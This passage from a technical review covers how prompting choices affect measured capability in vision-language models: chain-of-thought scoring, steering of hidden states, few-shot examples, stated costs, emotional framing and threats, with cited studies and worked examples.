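The wrong predictions were not random either. When Li and colleagues shuffled the contents of the options, the first option won 93.54% of the time under CoT-prefix scoring, whatever it contained. Renormalising the letter probabilities so that they add up to one would not fix this, because the ranking among the letters had changed too. Retraining only the model's last step, which turns hidden states into token probabilities, raised the score to 70.90%. (The letters were improbable next tokens under both prompts on the questions with images. Their combined probability was about 2 in 100 million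 after the direct prompt, and fourteen times lower after the step-by-step sentence.)

The size of the effect depends on the wording, the dataset and the model. Ending the prompt with just "Reasoning:" lowered accuracy by only 3.58 points. On AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, the full sentence lowered the same model's accuracy by 54 points. LLaVA-1.5-7B lost only 3 points on ScienceQA questions with images. On MMBench, accuracy rose from 93.31% to 99.11%. So a tester can't correct for the error by adding a fixed number of points.

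If the prompt asks for reasoning, the model must finish reasoning before the tester scores its answer. The tester can parse the final choice from the text and report how often parsing fails, or add a short cue such as "Answer: (" after the rationale and compare the probabilities of the answer letters at that point. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (Zhang, 2026) uses the second method on 15 open-weight VLMs, with up to 512 tokens for the rationale. This method gives every response an answer, but the tester still needs to check how many rationales the token limit cut off.

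### Text reasoning and visually grounded reasoning

The same rule applies when interpreting a study of how reasoning prompts affect information inside the model. Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, asked ten open-weight VLMs with 4 to 32 billion parameters which quadrant of a picture an object was in. For each quadrant *q*, they averaged the hidden states at the word that names the object to get a vector *C*_q. They then shifted the hidden state at that word along *C*_target − *C*_source to steer the model from the true quadrant (the source) towards another (the target). They call this direction patching, and compared each shift with a random one of the same size.

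The shift changed answers in all ten models when the prompt ended with "Answer with only the letter (A–D)." At the most responsive layer, it produced the target letter 8 to 33 percentage points more often than the random shift did. With "Let's think step by step.", the effect was below 1 point in eight models, but it was 12 points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 4 points in InternVL2.5-8B. The effect was again present in all ten models under a visually grounded prompt, which told the model to look carefully at the image and describe where the object was. It ranged from 2 points in Gemma-3-27B to 40 in Janus-Pro-7B.

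Wang and Xu conclude that abstract text reasoning blocks a route from spatial information to the answer, and that visual grounding keeps it open. But they scored the answer letters immediately after the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning (CoT-prefix scoring). The visually grounded prompt also ends with "Then answer with only the letter.", while the text prompt ends with an invitation to explain. These endings, rather than looking at the image, may account for most of the difference in results. A fairer comparison would give both prompts the same ending.

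Other results in the study also suggest that the information survives a text CoT prompt. In InternVL3-8B, the shift changed no answers under that prompt, but it raised the target letter's logit by 0.42 more than a random shift did, compared with 1.85 more under the letter-only prompt. Wang and Xu also let three models write out their rationales and applied the shift at the point where each model gave its letter. The target letter's logit rose there too, by 0.31 to 0.54 in the layer they report for all three. They therefore describe the suppression as immediate and don't claim that text CoT erases the signal.

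The models' written answers are more useful for choosing a prompt. Averaged over the ten models, accuracy on 120 questions was 63% with the letter-only prompt, 64% with the visually grounded prompt and 36% with text CoT. The text CoT result is hard to interpret because Wang and Xu cut off the output at 128 tokens. With that prompt, InternVL2.5-8B scored 4.2% and Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 9.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so many rationales probably ended before the model named a letter. The visually grounded prompt avoided this loss, but on average it was hardly better than asking for the letter alone. It has not yet been shown to bring out spatial knowledge that a direct question misses.

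The internal measure also predicted the written answers poorly. Janus-Pro-7B had the largest next-token effect of all under the visually grounded prompt, but shifting its hidden states towards wrong quadrants didn't lower the accuracy of its written answers (57.5% before, 60.3% after). In the other nine models, the same kind of shift lowered accuracy by 8 to 21 points under the letter-only prompt. Three models with almost no next-token effect under text CoT still lost 13 to 16 points of accuracy in their written answers when shifted.

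### How a rationale can override the image

CoT often lowers accuracy on spatial questions even when the scoring is sound, and the reason is unclear if a text prompt doesn't remove the spatial information. Zhang compared direct answers with CoT answers on 2,850 two-option questions about position, depth and distance. CoT significantly lowered accuracy in six of eight models, by 1.4 to 9.2 points, and raised it by 2.5 points in InternVL3.5-8B. Much of the drop came from one set of drawn shapes in which the front shape was always larger. Without that set, three models lost accuracy and one gained.

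Accuracy appears to have dropped because of what the rationale claimed, not because of its length. Neutral filler of the same length, placed in a separate turn, left accuracy within 2.3 points of the direct answers. Losing track of the image does not explain the drop either, since showing the image again after the rationale recovered at most 0.8 points.

To test this, Zhang used 151 photographs, each with a question about left and right. Mirroring a photograph reverses the correct answer. When seven models answered directly, mirroring moved their answers by 69.6 points on average, on a scale where 100 means the answer always follows the image. Each model then wrote a rationale for the original photograph. Zhang removed the rationale's concluding sentence, kept the rest fixed, and had the model answer with the photograph mirrored. The average effect of mirroring fell to 3.4 points.

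Some of this is reasonable behaviour, since a model that has just written "the cup is left of the plate" should give an answer that matches, and the photograph doesn't change partway through in ordinary use. The 125 cases where the rationale was already wrong about the original photograph are stronger evidence, because the model never used the image to correct itself.

A model can encode the correct answer even when its rationale is false. In three models, a linear probe at the word where the model stated which shape was in front recovered the true order with a balanced accuracy of 88% to 93%. This held even among cases where the models had written the same claim. So CoT can create a gap between what a model encodes and what it expresses, on questions that it would have answered correctly without CoT. Steering along the probe's direction did not improve accuracy overall.

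Across three sets of drawn shapes, chain-of-thought prompting turned 3,014 right answers into wrong ones. In 57% of these cases, the last relation in the rationale was false. In another 24%, the relation was true but the model chose the wrong option, mostly when the question reversed the relation. For example, a model might write that the circle is in front of the square and then answer "no" to "Is the square behind the circle?" The remaining 20% of the rationales stated no relation.

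CoT also turned 2,502 wrong answers into right ones on the same sets. When many models answer depth questions directly, they use the shortcut of treating whatever is lower in the picture as closer. Writing out the reasoning weakened this shortcut in all 13 open models that Zhang tested for it, which helped where the shortcut was misleading. Whether CoT helps on a spatial question therefore depends largely on whether the model's written description is more accurate than its direct answer, by enough to outweigh the errors it makes when choosing an option from that description. For depth questions about photographs, this comparison predicted the change in accuracy to within 1.3 points on average. A tester can apply it by scoring the descriptions themselves on a few dozen images before running a larger test.

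### Which tasks gain and which lose

*Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest comparison of direct and CoT answers, covering 14 general models and 12 kinds of task, with one to three datasets for each. On average, CoT raised scores by 6.1 points on mathematics, 4.9 on questions that span several images and 2.9 on science. It lowered them by 4.8 points on counting objects, 4.6 on locating an object in the image and 3.3 on questions that need outside knowledge about what the image shows. On logic and algorithm puzzles, CoT tended to help larger models and hurt smaller ones.

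The gains come when an answer takes several steps and the model can put the facts for those steps into words. Given several images, for instance, models tended to describe each one and then reason from the descriptions. The losses come mostly when the answer depends on one careful look and a written intermediate step adds a chance to misstate what the model saw. Counting had the largest average loss of the tasks that Jin and colleagues report, so adding "think step by step" may be a poor way to elicit a latent count. The card task is consistent with this pattern because its text is legible, its facts are easy to transcribe, and the difficulty lies in the search.

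Jin and colleagues split mathematics and logic problems into smaller questions to find where models are weak within a task. Models scored about 20 points higher on questions that needed only text than on those that needed the image. Jin and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 mark where in a rationale the model reconsidered its reasoning and where it reconsidered its reading of the image. The model reconsidered its reasoning most often in the middle of the rationale, but reconsidered the image steadily less as the rationale went on. It also paid less attention to the image as the text grew. Zhang's result with the repeated image suggests that fading attention is not the main problem in short rationales. It may matter more in long ones, which that experiment did not cover.

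The most extensive evidence on spatial questions comes from *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026), which used 13 benchmarks. CoT prompts lowered accuracy by about 3 points on average across several families of open models. Truncation is an unlikely explanation, since responses could be up to 32,768 tokens long. Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 62.68% to 59.68%. Its largest loss was on a benchmark about depth and distance (83.78% to 76.09%), but it did slightly better with CoT on two of the 13 benchmarks. For five GPT models the effect was small and mixed, from a gain of 0.5 points for GPT-4o to a loss of 1.2 points for GPT-5-nano.

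Kancheti and colleagues also replaced every image with a plain grey one and added the option "Cannot determine from the image". Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose that option in 76% of cases when answering directly, but in only 43% with CoT. Writing out its reasoning can lead a model to describe details that aren't in the image. When asked where a cave was in relation to some trees, one model trained to reason gave coordinates for both, although the image was blank. Its standard prompt tells it to pick the most relevant option when the answer is unclear, which may explain part of its poor score. A tester who sees CoT raise accuracy should therefore repeat the test with blank images to find out how much of the gain comes from plausible guessing.

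### Models trained to reason

Some models learn to write long rationales through reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. This training generally did not fix the problems above in the eight such models that Kancheti and colleagues tested, all built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Seven scored below the original model's direct answers, and the eighth, Vision-G1, scored 0.6 points above them. Six of the eight did slightly better when they were not prompted to reason.

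When the original model also uses CoT, six of the eight trained models score higher than it does. The training seems to have recovered most of the accuracy that CoT loses on spatial questions, without making reasoning better than answering directly. One of the eight, GThinker, scored 23 points lower without its reasoning prompt because it produced long runs of empty lines. A direct-answer baseline for a model trained to reason can therefore be as misleading as a CoT score with a tight token limit.

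Jin and colleagues likewise found only small average gains in five open models trained to reason, and suggest that the models' training focused too much on mathematics. Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking improved much more on its base model, by 24.7 points on algorithm puzzles. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. In Zhang's tests, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking lost 1.4 points with its rationale, while the ordinary Qwen3-VL-8B lost 3.5. The 32-billion-parameter version followed its own false statements in the same way, so size alone did not help.

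Zhang also tested six frontier models through their commercial interfaces, and CoT did not harm them. Their written relations were as accurate as their direct answers. When a swapped image contradicted what they had written, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon answered from the image, while Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4 answered from their text. But Zhang ran the last three with reasoning off, whereas Claude and GPT reasoned again before giving the final answer, so the difference may come from the setting rather than the models. A tester who finds that a model ignores the image after writing should therefore repeat the test with reasoning on before attributing the problem to the prompt.

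## Prompting with worked examples and explicit rules

Worked examples and explicit rules give the model information about the task, unlike a reasoning instruction such as "think step by step." When an example or rule leads to a correct answer, the tester therefore has to work out how much of the answer came from the prompt.

A few-shot example can supply the output format, such as a single number instead of a sentence. It can also reveal the possible answers if the question doesn't list them, or show the mapping from picture to answer that the task is about. If the example closely resembles the test item, its answer may also be the answer to the test item. A model that needed only the format or the possible answers already had the capability, so these cases count as elicitation, but an answer copied from the example isn't evidence of the capability.

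The mapping from inputs to answers is harder to classify as latent or newly learned. *Mimicking or Reasoning* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) separates tasks that are well defined without examples from tasks that need them. "How many people are in the boat?" has one correct answer with or without examples. But if a harbour office sorts boats into "type A" and "type B" by its own criterion, nobody can tell a boat's type without seeing some sorted boats. A model that gets the type right after four examples has learned the criterion from the prompt, which is a real ability but not evidence that it knew the criterion beforehand.

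### One photograph, four prompts

Suppose a photograph shows a dinghy with seven people and five life jackets, and the question is "Are there enough life jackets for everyone on board? Answer yes or no." The correct answer is "no".

| Added before the question | New information | Left to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (zero-shot) | None | Counting people and jackets, comparing the counts |
| A photograph of four people and four jackets, answered "yes" (one-shot) | The form of an answer, and one case in which "yes" is right | The same, but it may copy the "yes" |
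| The same, plus four people and three jackets, answered "no" (two-shot) | One jacket fewer can change the answer | The same, with less reason to favour "yes" |
| "Answer yes only if there are at least as many jackets as people." (rule) | The whole mapping, in words | Counting, and applying the rule |

The two examples also fit a different rule, that four or more jackets are always enough, which would give a "yes" for the dinghy. A stated rule singles out one mapping, which a few examples rarely do. In this case stating the rule adds little, because a model that can interpret "enough" correctly already has it. If the question were which boats the harbour office counts as type A, the rule would supply everything the model needs except the ability to perceive the boats.

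An example can also be text only: "In another photograph, four people share three life jackets. Are there enough? No." This shows how to get from the counts to an answer, but not how to get the counts from a picture. An example with an image can show both, provided the model also extracts the counts from that image.

### Do models use the example images?

An early study, *VL-ICL Bench* (2024), found that examples added little on the usual image-to-text tests and that models learned the answer format at best. But those tests may not need example images. In *True Multimodal In-Context Learning Needs Attention to the Visual Context* (2025), Chen, Liu and colleagues ran Qwen2-VL on VQAv2, a large set of general questions about photographs. The model scored 78.6% with no examples, 78.7% with four examples without their images, and 79.1% with the images included.

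Chen and colleagues then built seven tasks meant to be unsolvable without the example images. In one, the answer is the product of the two numbers a clock's hands point to, a rule the model can learn only from example clocks shown with their answers. The table gives average percent accuracy over the seven tasks.

| Model | No examples | Four, text only | Four, with images | Four, with the most similar images |
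|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 36.38 | 41.00 | 77.67 | 79.71 |
| Idefics3 | 25.95 | 29.05 | 41.95 | 43.43 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 23.00 | 27.86 | 44.62 | 47.05 |

Chen and colleagues emphasise how much the models neglect the example images, and even Qwen2-VL reached only 31% on the clock task. Yet its average was almost 37 points higher with the images than with text-only examples, so it must have used them on other tasks. The text-only examples kept the questions and answers but didn't describe the missing images, so they were weaker than the verbal example above. The gain from the images is still poor evidence of latent capability, because the question alone does not define the task. Twenty human participants also generally failed without examples for this reason.

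Huang and colleagues tested tasks that are well defined without examples, using open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They compared the zero-shot score on three reasoning benchmarks with the best score from one, two, four or eight examples. Examples raised the score in only about a third of the 42 comparisons, and never by more than 3.3 points, even though picking the best of four scores favours them.

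The large gains were elsewhere and seem to come from learning the expected answer format. Llama-3.2-11B rose from 53.87% to 74.63% on TextVQA and from 20.05% to 44.03% on OK-VQA, where scoring depends on matching a reference answer. The same model gained at most 1.3 points on the three reasoning benchmarks, where another language model judged the answers. The tasks differ in other ways too, but Huang and colleagues describe an older model that lost marks for a correct answer because it used two words instead of one.

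Examples can also teach a model the wrong format. LLaVA-CoT, a model trained to write out its reasoning, scored 56.26% on the M³CoT benchmark with no examples, 42.28% with eight examples that gave only the answers, and 50.99% with eight that included reasoning. Testers who combine few-shot examples with chain-of-thought should therefore write the examples in the format they want the model to use.

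In *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, Wang and Li (2026) gave models the same tasks in text and in images. Models did about equally well on both versions without examples, but clearly worse on the image version when given a few examples. Wang and Li distinguish between inferring a mapping from the examples and applying it to the test item, and find that models do not reliably apply the mapping.

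### When examples bring out what a model can already do

The most favourable evidence comes from images that contradict what a model learned in training. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used 650 ordinary images and 510 edited ones in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*. The edited images included a peacock with three legs, a recoloured animal and a diamond-shaped stop sign. An image generator produced both kinds so that signs of editing would not reveal which images had been changed. The questions were about number, colour, shape, direction and position.

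With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL-235B improved by 27.2 points on the edited images and 2.9 on the ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on the edited images and lost 1.6 on the ordinary ones. If the examples had taught only the answer format, they should have helped with both kinds of image. Models with around 30 billion parameters from four other families improved by 11.5 to 30.3 points on the two kinds combined.

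Wang and colleagues explain this with a mixture of ways of answering. With *x* for the image and question, *D* for the examples and *s* for a way of answering,

p(a | x, D) = Σₛ p(a | x, s) · p(s | x, D).

Suppose a model is asked how many legs the animal in a picture has. One method, *s*, is to recognise the animal and recall its usual number of legs. Another is to count the legs in the picture. The examples, *D*, change how likely the model is to use each method, p(s | x, D), but not how well each method works, p(a | x, s), where *x* is the input and *a* is the answer.

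Suppose a model recalls the usual number 80% of the time and counts the other 20%, and its counts are right 90% of the time. On edited animals, where recall always fails, it gets 18% right. If examples raise the share of counting to 70%, it gets 63% right. On ordinary animals, where recall always works, the same change lowers accuracy from 98% to 93%. Qwen3-VL-32B showed this pattern on legs, gaining 32.6 points on edited animals and losing 7.0 on ordinary ones. If the model's counts were right only 30% of the time, no set of examples could raise its accuracy on edited animals above 30%.

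Wang and colleagues mixed ordinary and edited images in the examples, which could have led a model to expect odd animals and avoid the usual number. That would not explain a gain of 32.6 points, because the possible answers ran from one to five, and guessing among the other four would be right only about a quarter of the time. The results on direction are less convincing, because "up" and "down" were correct only for edited images. The examples included both, so they may have worked partly by showing that these rare answers occur.

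A second experiment avoids this problem because it uses no examples. Wang and colleagues blocked the image positions whose hidden states decoded to words such as "peacock". Accuracy on legs rose by 14.2 points in Qwen3-VL-32B and from 40.9% to 58.8% in Gemma-4-31B. Blocking the same number of random positions helped less. Blocking positions gave the models no information about the task, so they must already have been able to give the additional correct answers.

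Wang and colleagues also infer that if errors persist despite good examples, the model probably lacks the visual capability. That inference is weak for small models. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL gained less from examples, and shuffling the answers in the examples made little difference to small models, which suggests that they hardly used the content. Most of the evidence that models encode counts they don't express comes from models of this size or smaller. Examples may fail to elicit those counts simply because the models can't use examples.

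The diagnosis is also uncertain for high counts. On 450 drawings of 8 to 16 shapes, the effect of examples varied from count to count, and accuracy on some counts, such as 10 and 15, fell below the zero-shot level. This supports the view that examples don't teach counting. But the models may still have represented the correct count internally, since Khoshnoodi and Bargal could decode counts of 14 to 20 repetitions from a model that wrote the wrong number. A linear probe on the same drawings would help to determine whether they did.

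### Four examples and a rule against a probe

*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song et al., 2026) compared prompting with probing on a text-only task. Models classified requests to an AI assistant by whether they need outside information, whether they need calculation or other processing, and whether they change something in the world, such as making a booking. The prompt defined the three distinctions and gave four solved examples. On 920 requests, Llama 3.1 8B got all three labels right in 68.04% of cases, while linear probes on its hidden states did so in 94.02%. In three other models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the gap was between 25 and 38 percentage points.

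Much of this gap probably reflects what the probes learned from their labels. They had 1,600 labelled requests, while the prompt had four, too few to include one from each of the eight classes. Choo and colleagues also trained a classifier on only the words and character sequences of the same 1,600 requests. It scored 85.98%, about 18 points more than the prompted answers, so only the remaining 8 points of Llama's 26-point gap clearly depend on its hidden states. On a separate set of misleadingly worded requests, the probes beat this kind of classifier by more (60.45% against 35.91%), but Choo and colleagues report no prompted answers for that set.

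Prompting came close to the probe on one of the three distinctions, whether a request changes something. Llama answered 98.04% correctly, against 99.24% for the probe. The prompt for this distinction included a mechanical rule to go by the literal verb, so "find a hotel" changes nothing even if the user means to book one later. On whether a request needs outside information, which takes more judgement, Llama scored 78.80% and the probe 97.28%. The rule may explain the smaller gap on the first distinction, although that distinction may also be easier.

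The method of comparing a probe with a prompted answer on identical items also applies to VLMs, as does counting how often only one of the two is right. For Llama, only the probe was right on 29.6% of requests, and only the prompted answer on 3.6%. The size of the gap doesn't carry over to VLMs. The requests contained no images, so the models could not fail at perception, and the categories were the researchers' own. Choo and colleagues also say that other prompts might have elicited the labels.

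Trying the same prompt on a stronger model can help show whether the prompt is at fault. In *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026), another text-only study, LLaMA-3.2-1B scored 0.93 at recognising rhetorical parallelism when probed but 0.18 when prompted, while GPT-5.2 reached 0.90, on a scale where 1 is perfect. If a stronger VLM succeeds with the same rule and examples, the prompt probably contains what a model needs, and the weaker model's failure has another cause.

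### Choosing the examples

A test with only two or four examples is weak. Larger Qwen3-VL models were still improving between 16 and 32 examples, and Wang and colleagues argue that earlier attempts to correct leg counts failed because they used too few examples and too little variety in the answers. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports substantial further gains with up to almost 2,000 examples, though not for open-weight models such as Llama 3.2-Vision. Adding examples can also reduce performance. Qwen3.5-4B improved with 4 examples but declined at 16, possibly because 16 or more examples with images can take up over 100,000 tokens. A tester should therefore try several numbers of examples and check how many images the model can handle.

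The answers in the examples should be balanced. If three of four examples have the answer "no" and so do 70% of the test items, a model can score 70% by always repeating the most common answer in the examples. Wang and colleagues draw the same number of examples for each answer and fill the remaining places at random. With 16 examples and six possible answers, each answer appears at least twice.

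The order of the examples also matters, because models sometimes copy the answer of a recent, similar example. With two examples, the tester can run both orders, but with more it is safer to use several sets in random order and report the spread. A result from a single set may reflect those particular examples more than the model. Wang and colleagues use ten sets per task for each number of examples.

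Choosing the examples most similar to the test item often raises accuracy, but it also makes copying an example's answer more likely to work. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it helped mainly with classifying unfamiliar characters, where it added 9 to 17 points in all three models. On the other six tasks, it never added more than about two points. The most similar images probably often showed the same character with its name attached. That may be useful in a product, but random selection is better for testing latent capability.

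Leakage is the extreme case, in which the prompt contains the test item or its answer. *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (2025) also retrieves similar images, but only from a collection separate from the evaluation sets. Wang and colleagues remove the test images from the pool of examples. Cropped or edited versions of those images must also be removed, as they must from a probe's training set. Answers can also leak through selection. A tester who tries ten sets of examples and reports the one that did best on the test items has used the test answers to write the prompt, as has a tester who rewords a rule until the model gets those items right.

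Two controls show which parts of the examples the model used. Removing the images from the examples tests whether the images mattered. Shuffling the answers among the examples keeps the format and the set of answers but destroys the mapping from inputs to answers. If accuracy stays the same after shuffling, the model was not using that mapping, and any gain over zero-shot prompting came from something else in the prompt, most likely the format.

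### What success or failure with a rule means

If a model answers correctly once the prompt states the life-jacket rule, it can count people and jackets and compare the numbers when told to, but it may just be following instructions. The tester can check this by reversing the rule and asking for "yes" when there are fewer jackets than people. If the model is just as accurate under the reversed rule, the test has measured its perception and its ability to follow a stated rule. It has not shown that the model would make the comparison without being told to, which matters if users will ask the question without stating the rule.

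A model's failure is more informative when the prompt states a rule. A model that fails the plain question may have misunderstood what the tester wanted. When a clear rule and the picture together determine the answer, a missing hint is no longer a good explanation. If the response is complete and readable, the model must have misperceived the picture or misapplied the rule.

The tester can separate these by replacing the picture with the facts in words: "There are seven people and five life jackets." If the model still answers incorrectly, it can't apply the rule as worded. If it answers correctly, its answers to the separate counting questions show whether it misperceived the picture. Sometimes the model handles every part separately but still fails the full task, as in Dai and colleagues' card task. A clearer rule is then unlikely to help, though letting the model write down both counts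 before it answers might.

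## Prompting with high stakes, costs and rewards

Testers often treat four kinds of high-stakes framing as one, though they can affect an answer quite differently. The invented samples below all accompany the question "How many people are in the dinghy?"

| Framing | Sample | Does it change which answer is best? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional appeal | "I'm very anxious about this, so please get it right." | No |
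| Threat or tip to the model | "I'll pay you $100 for a correct count." | No |
| Warning of harm to others | "If the number is too low, someone may drown." | Perhaps, since a high guess is now safer |
| Numerical costs | "Each person you miss costs 5 points. Each person too many costs 1." | Yes, if the model is unsure |

Suppose a model gives "5" a probability of 60% and "7" a probability of 40%. If all mistakes are equally bad, it should answer "5". Under the numerical penalties in the table, "5" has an expected penalty of 0.4 × 2 × 5 = 4 points and "7" has one of 0.6 × 2 × 1 = 1.2 points, so the model should answer "7". That answer is correct because there are seven people in the boat, but the model hasn't seen anything it had missed before.

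### How stated costs move the threshold

The same thing happens with two actions. In the grid game of Majumdar and colleagues, a player holding a lever can release it or keep holding. One of their prompts set a cost of 2 for releasing before the other player has crossed the gate, and a cost of 1 for holding on after the crossing. If *p* is the probability that the crossing has happened, then

expected cost of releasing = 2(1 − *p*),
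expected cost of holding = *p*.

Releasing has the lower expected penalty when 2(1 − *p*) < *p*, which means *p* > 2/3. If both mistakes had the same penalty, the threshold would be 1/2, whether that penalty was 1 point or 1,000, because only the ratio matters. Given the same evidence, an ideal agent that puts the probability at 0.6 would therefore release if the penalties were equal but hold if they were 2 and 1.

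A hypothetical test shows how this affects accuracy. An ideal agent sees 100 scenes with a crossing and 100 without, and estimates *p* for each.

| Estimated *p* | Scenes with a crossing | Scenes without |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | 20 | 70 |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | 25 | 20 |
| Above 2/3 | 55 | 10 |

Under equal costs, the agent is right in 80 of the scenes with a crossing and 70 of those without. Under costs of 2 and 1, caution lowers its score to 55 on scenes with a crossing and raises it to 90 on those without. Overall accuracy falls from 75% to 72.5%, but the agent did what the prompt asked, because the total cost, counted at 2 and 1, falls from 80 to 65.

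Changing the mix of scenes can reverse the result. If the test had three scenes without a crossing for every scene with one, and the agent behaved the same way within each class, its accuracy would rise from 72.5% to 81.25%. A tester who reported only that figure would probably conclude that the prompt had elicited a capability. Majumdar and colleagues' task carries a real risk of this mistake because "don't release" is the right answer in three of its four kinds of scene.

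Reporting accuracy separately for each class exposes the shift. If the tester can read token probabilities, the AUROC of the probability of "release" is also useful, because it doesn't depend on the threshold. In the example, the AUROC is the same under both prompts.

Shifting a model's decision threshold can sometimes count as elicitation. For example, a model might always answer "hold" but give "release" a higher probability after a crossing than before one. Lowering its threshold for answering "release" could make it answer correctly in both classes. But a warning about releasing too early would push it further towards "hold".

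### Emotional appeals, threats and tips in text models

*Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) popularized the idea that emotional prompts improve language models. Its method, EmotionPrompt, adds sentences such as "This is very important to my career" to a prompt. The researchers wrote 11 of these sentences and tested them with six text models on 45 tasks. They report relative improvements of 8% on the Instruction Induction tasks and 115% on the BIG-Bench tasks.

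The average scores are much less impressive. On Instruction Induction without solved examples, the original prompts averaged 51.65% and the emotional ones 51.98%. Three of the six models improved and three got worse, including GPT-4, which fell from 80.75% to 78.96%. Picking the best of the 11 emotional sentences raises the average to 55.24%, but that choice uses the test scores, and the best of 11 harmless variations would usually beat the original prompt at least slightly. On BIG-Bench, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is a human expert, the average rose from 10.16 to 10.61. Relative improvements mean little when baselines are this low (Llama 2 started at 0.06).

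A broader test of newer text models found about as little effect. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put short first-person sentences expressing one of six emotions before questions from six benchmarks. Most changes in accuracy were close to zero. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, four models scored about 94% to 95% without the sentence, and adding it changed their scores by at most 1.8 points. Changing "I am afraid" to "I am extremely afraid" made little difference on medical questions. Paraphrasing the GSM8K questions had a larger effect, lowering accuracy by 1.3 to 7.8 points, so a tester who adds an emotional sentence should not change the question's wording.

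Threats and tips have done no better. In 2025 Meincke and colleagues at Wharton's Generative AI Labs tested both on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions, partly because Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had said that models tend to do better when threatened. Neither generally had a significant effect on average scores. A prompt could greatly raise or lower performance on individual questions, but the researchers saw no way to know in advance which questions it would help.

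A prompt can change many answers without changing the average score. If a threat corrects 8 answers out of 100 and makes 8 others wrong, the score stays the same, but someone who looks only at the corrected answers may conclude that the threat helps. Some of these changes would also occur if the tester ran the same prompt twice with random sampling. Repeating each question several times under each prompt shows how much of the change is noise.

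Zhao and colleagues found that some of the variation is predictable. They trained a small network to choose an emotion for each question, using records of which emotions had led to correct answers on a training set. On new questions from five benchmarks, it matched or beat the average of the fixed emotions. This gives some hope that framing can elicit correct answers, but it doesn't support using one stressful sentence for every question. The network also learned from labelled answers, and choosing among six prompts is a form of prompt search.

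### Do models follow the numbers?

The threshold calculation assumes an agent that weighs penalties against probabilities. Models often don't, at least when choosing between answering and abstaining. In an extreme example of such a prompt, *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) offered 11 frontier models 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −100 for a wrong answer. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if *p* − 100(1 − *p*) > 0, so an ideal agent would need to be more than 99% sure.

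*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models kept answering as the stated penalty rose, even when abstaining was the better choice, and their average scores became strongly negative. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer had a negligible effect.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested the effect of the scoring values separately from that of the prompt's wording. He gave text models with 3 to 8 billion parameters short factual questions under a rule that awards 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and *t* for abstaining. Answering therefore has the higher expected score only when the probability of being correct, *p*, exceeds *t*. At *t* = 0.75, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in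 place, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased it. The models barely responded to the threshold even when Moon told them the probability that a proposed answer was correct, so that they only had to compare two numbers.

Larger models may do better. Moon notes that four frontier models in an earlier study abstained more as the threshold rose, though at high thresholds they still scored worse than if they had always abstained. When a small model changes its answer under a cost prompt, it is more likely to be reacting to the prompt's wording than calculating expected costs.

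Wording can change a model's advice even when the probabilities are equivalent. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models for advice in 240 high-stakes scenarios from fields such as medicine and finance, expressing the same probability as a possible gain or a possible loss. The category of advice changed in 32.4% of groups of matched prompts, mostly between a definite and an uncertain recommendation rather than between opposite ones. For example, a model may hedge when told there is a 10% chance of drowning but not when told there is a 90% chance of rescue.

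A simple control is to swap the costs. If holding too long costs 2 and releasing too early costs 1, the threshold drops to 1/3, and a model that uses the costs should release more often. If its answers are the same under both versions, it isn't using the costs.

### Evidence from vision-language models

There is little direct evidence on VLMs. Majumdar and colleagues included cost and high-stakes prompts in their sweep, but the other multimodal studies mostly measure refusals or invented answers and don't check whether the model encodes an answer it fails to give.

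*ESC* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) added emotional cues to harmful requests with images and tested five open-weight VLMs. Compliance fell by 7.2 to 26.4 percentage points, with the largest drop in LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 71.6% to 45.2%. Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as self-correction and more careful reasoning. But refusing more requests of every kind would also lower compliance, and the test included no harmless requests to rule this out.

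They also built a system in which a second VLM checks the first answer, sends emotional feedback if it disagrees, and then chooses between the old and new answers. This raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores by 0.1 to 2.5 points on five reasoning benchmarks. Qwen2-VL-7B rose from 50.8% to 80.4% on yes/no questions about which objects a picture contains. But its original F1 score was only 3.4%, so it must have answered "yes" for hardly any of the objects that were present, and much of the gain may come from fixing a faulty baseline. The gains could also come from the second model's judgement rather than the emotional feedback, since the paper compares emotional with plain feedback only on harmful requests.

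In that comparison, the classic sentence about the user's career did worse than a plain request to check the answer. LLaVA-1.5-7B complied with 54.4% of harmful requests after the career sentence, 48.6% after "Please review your answer carefully and revise it if needed," and 31.2% after the system's own emotional feedback. So emotional wording can change a VLM's behaviour, but there is little evidence here that it helps the model use the picture.

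In *Tone Matters*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how pressure to answer affects three open-weight VLMs, using 600 images with a crucial detail missing, such as a badge with an illegible name. The mildest prompt asked whether the name was clearly visible, the next asked the model to try to transcribe it, and the strongest demanded the name "without refusal, explanation, or deviation". The models invented answers far more often under the second prompt than the first. The rate then fell at some of the stronger levels, though at a different point in each model.

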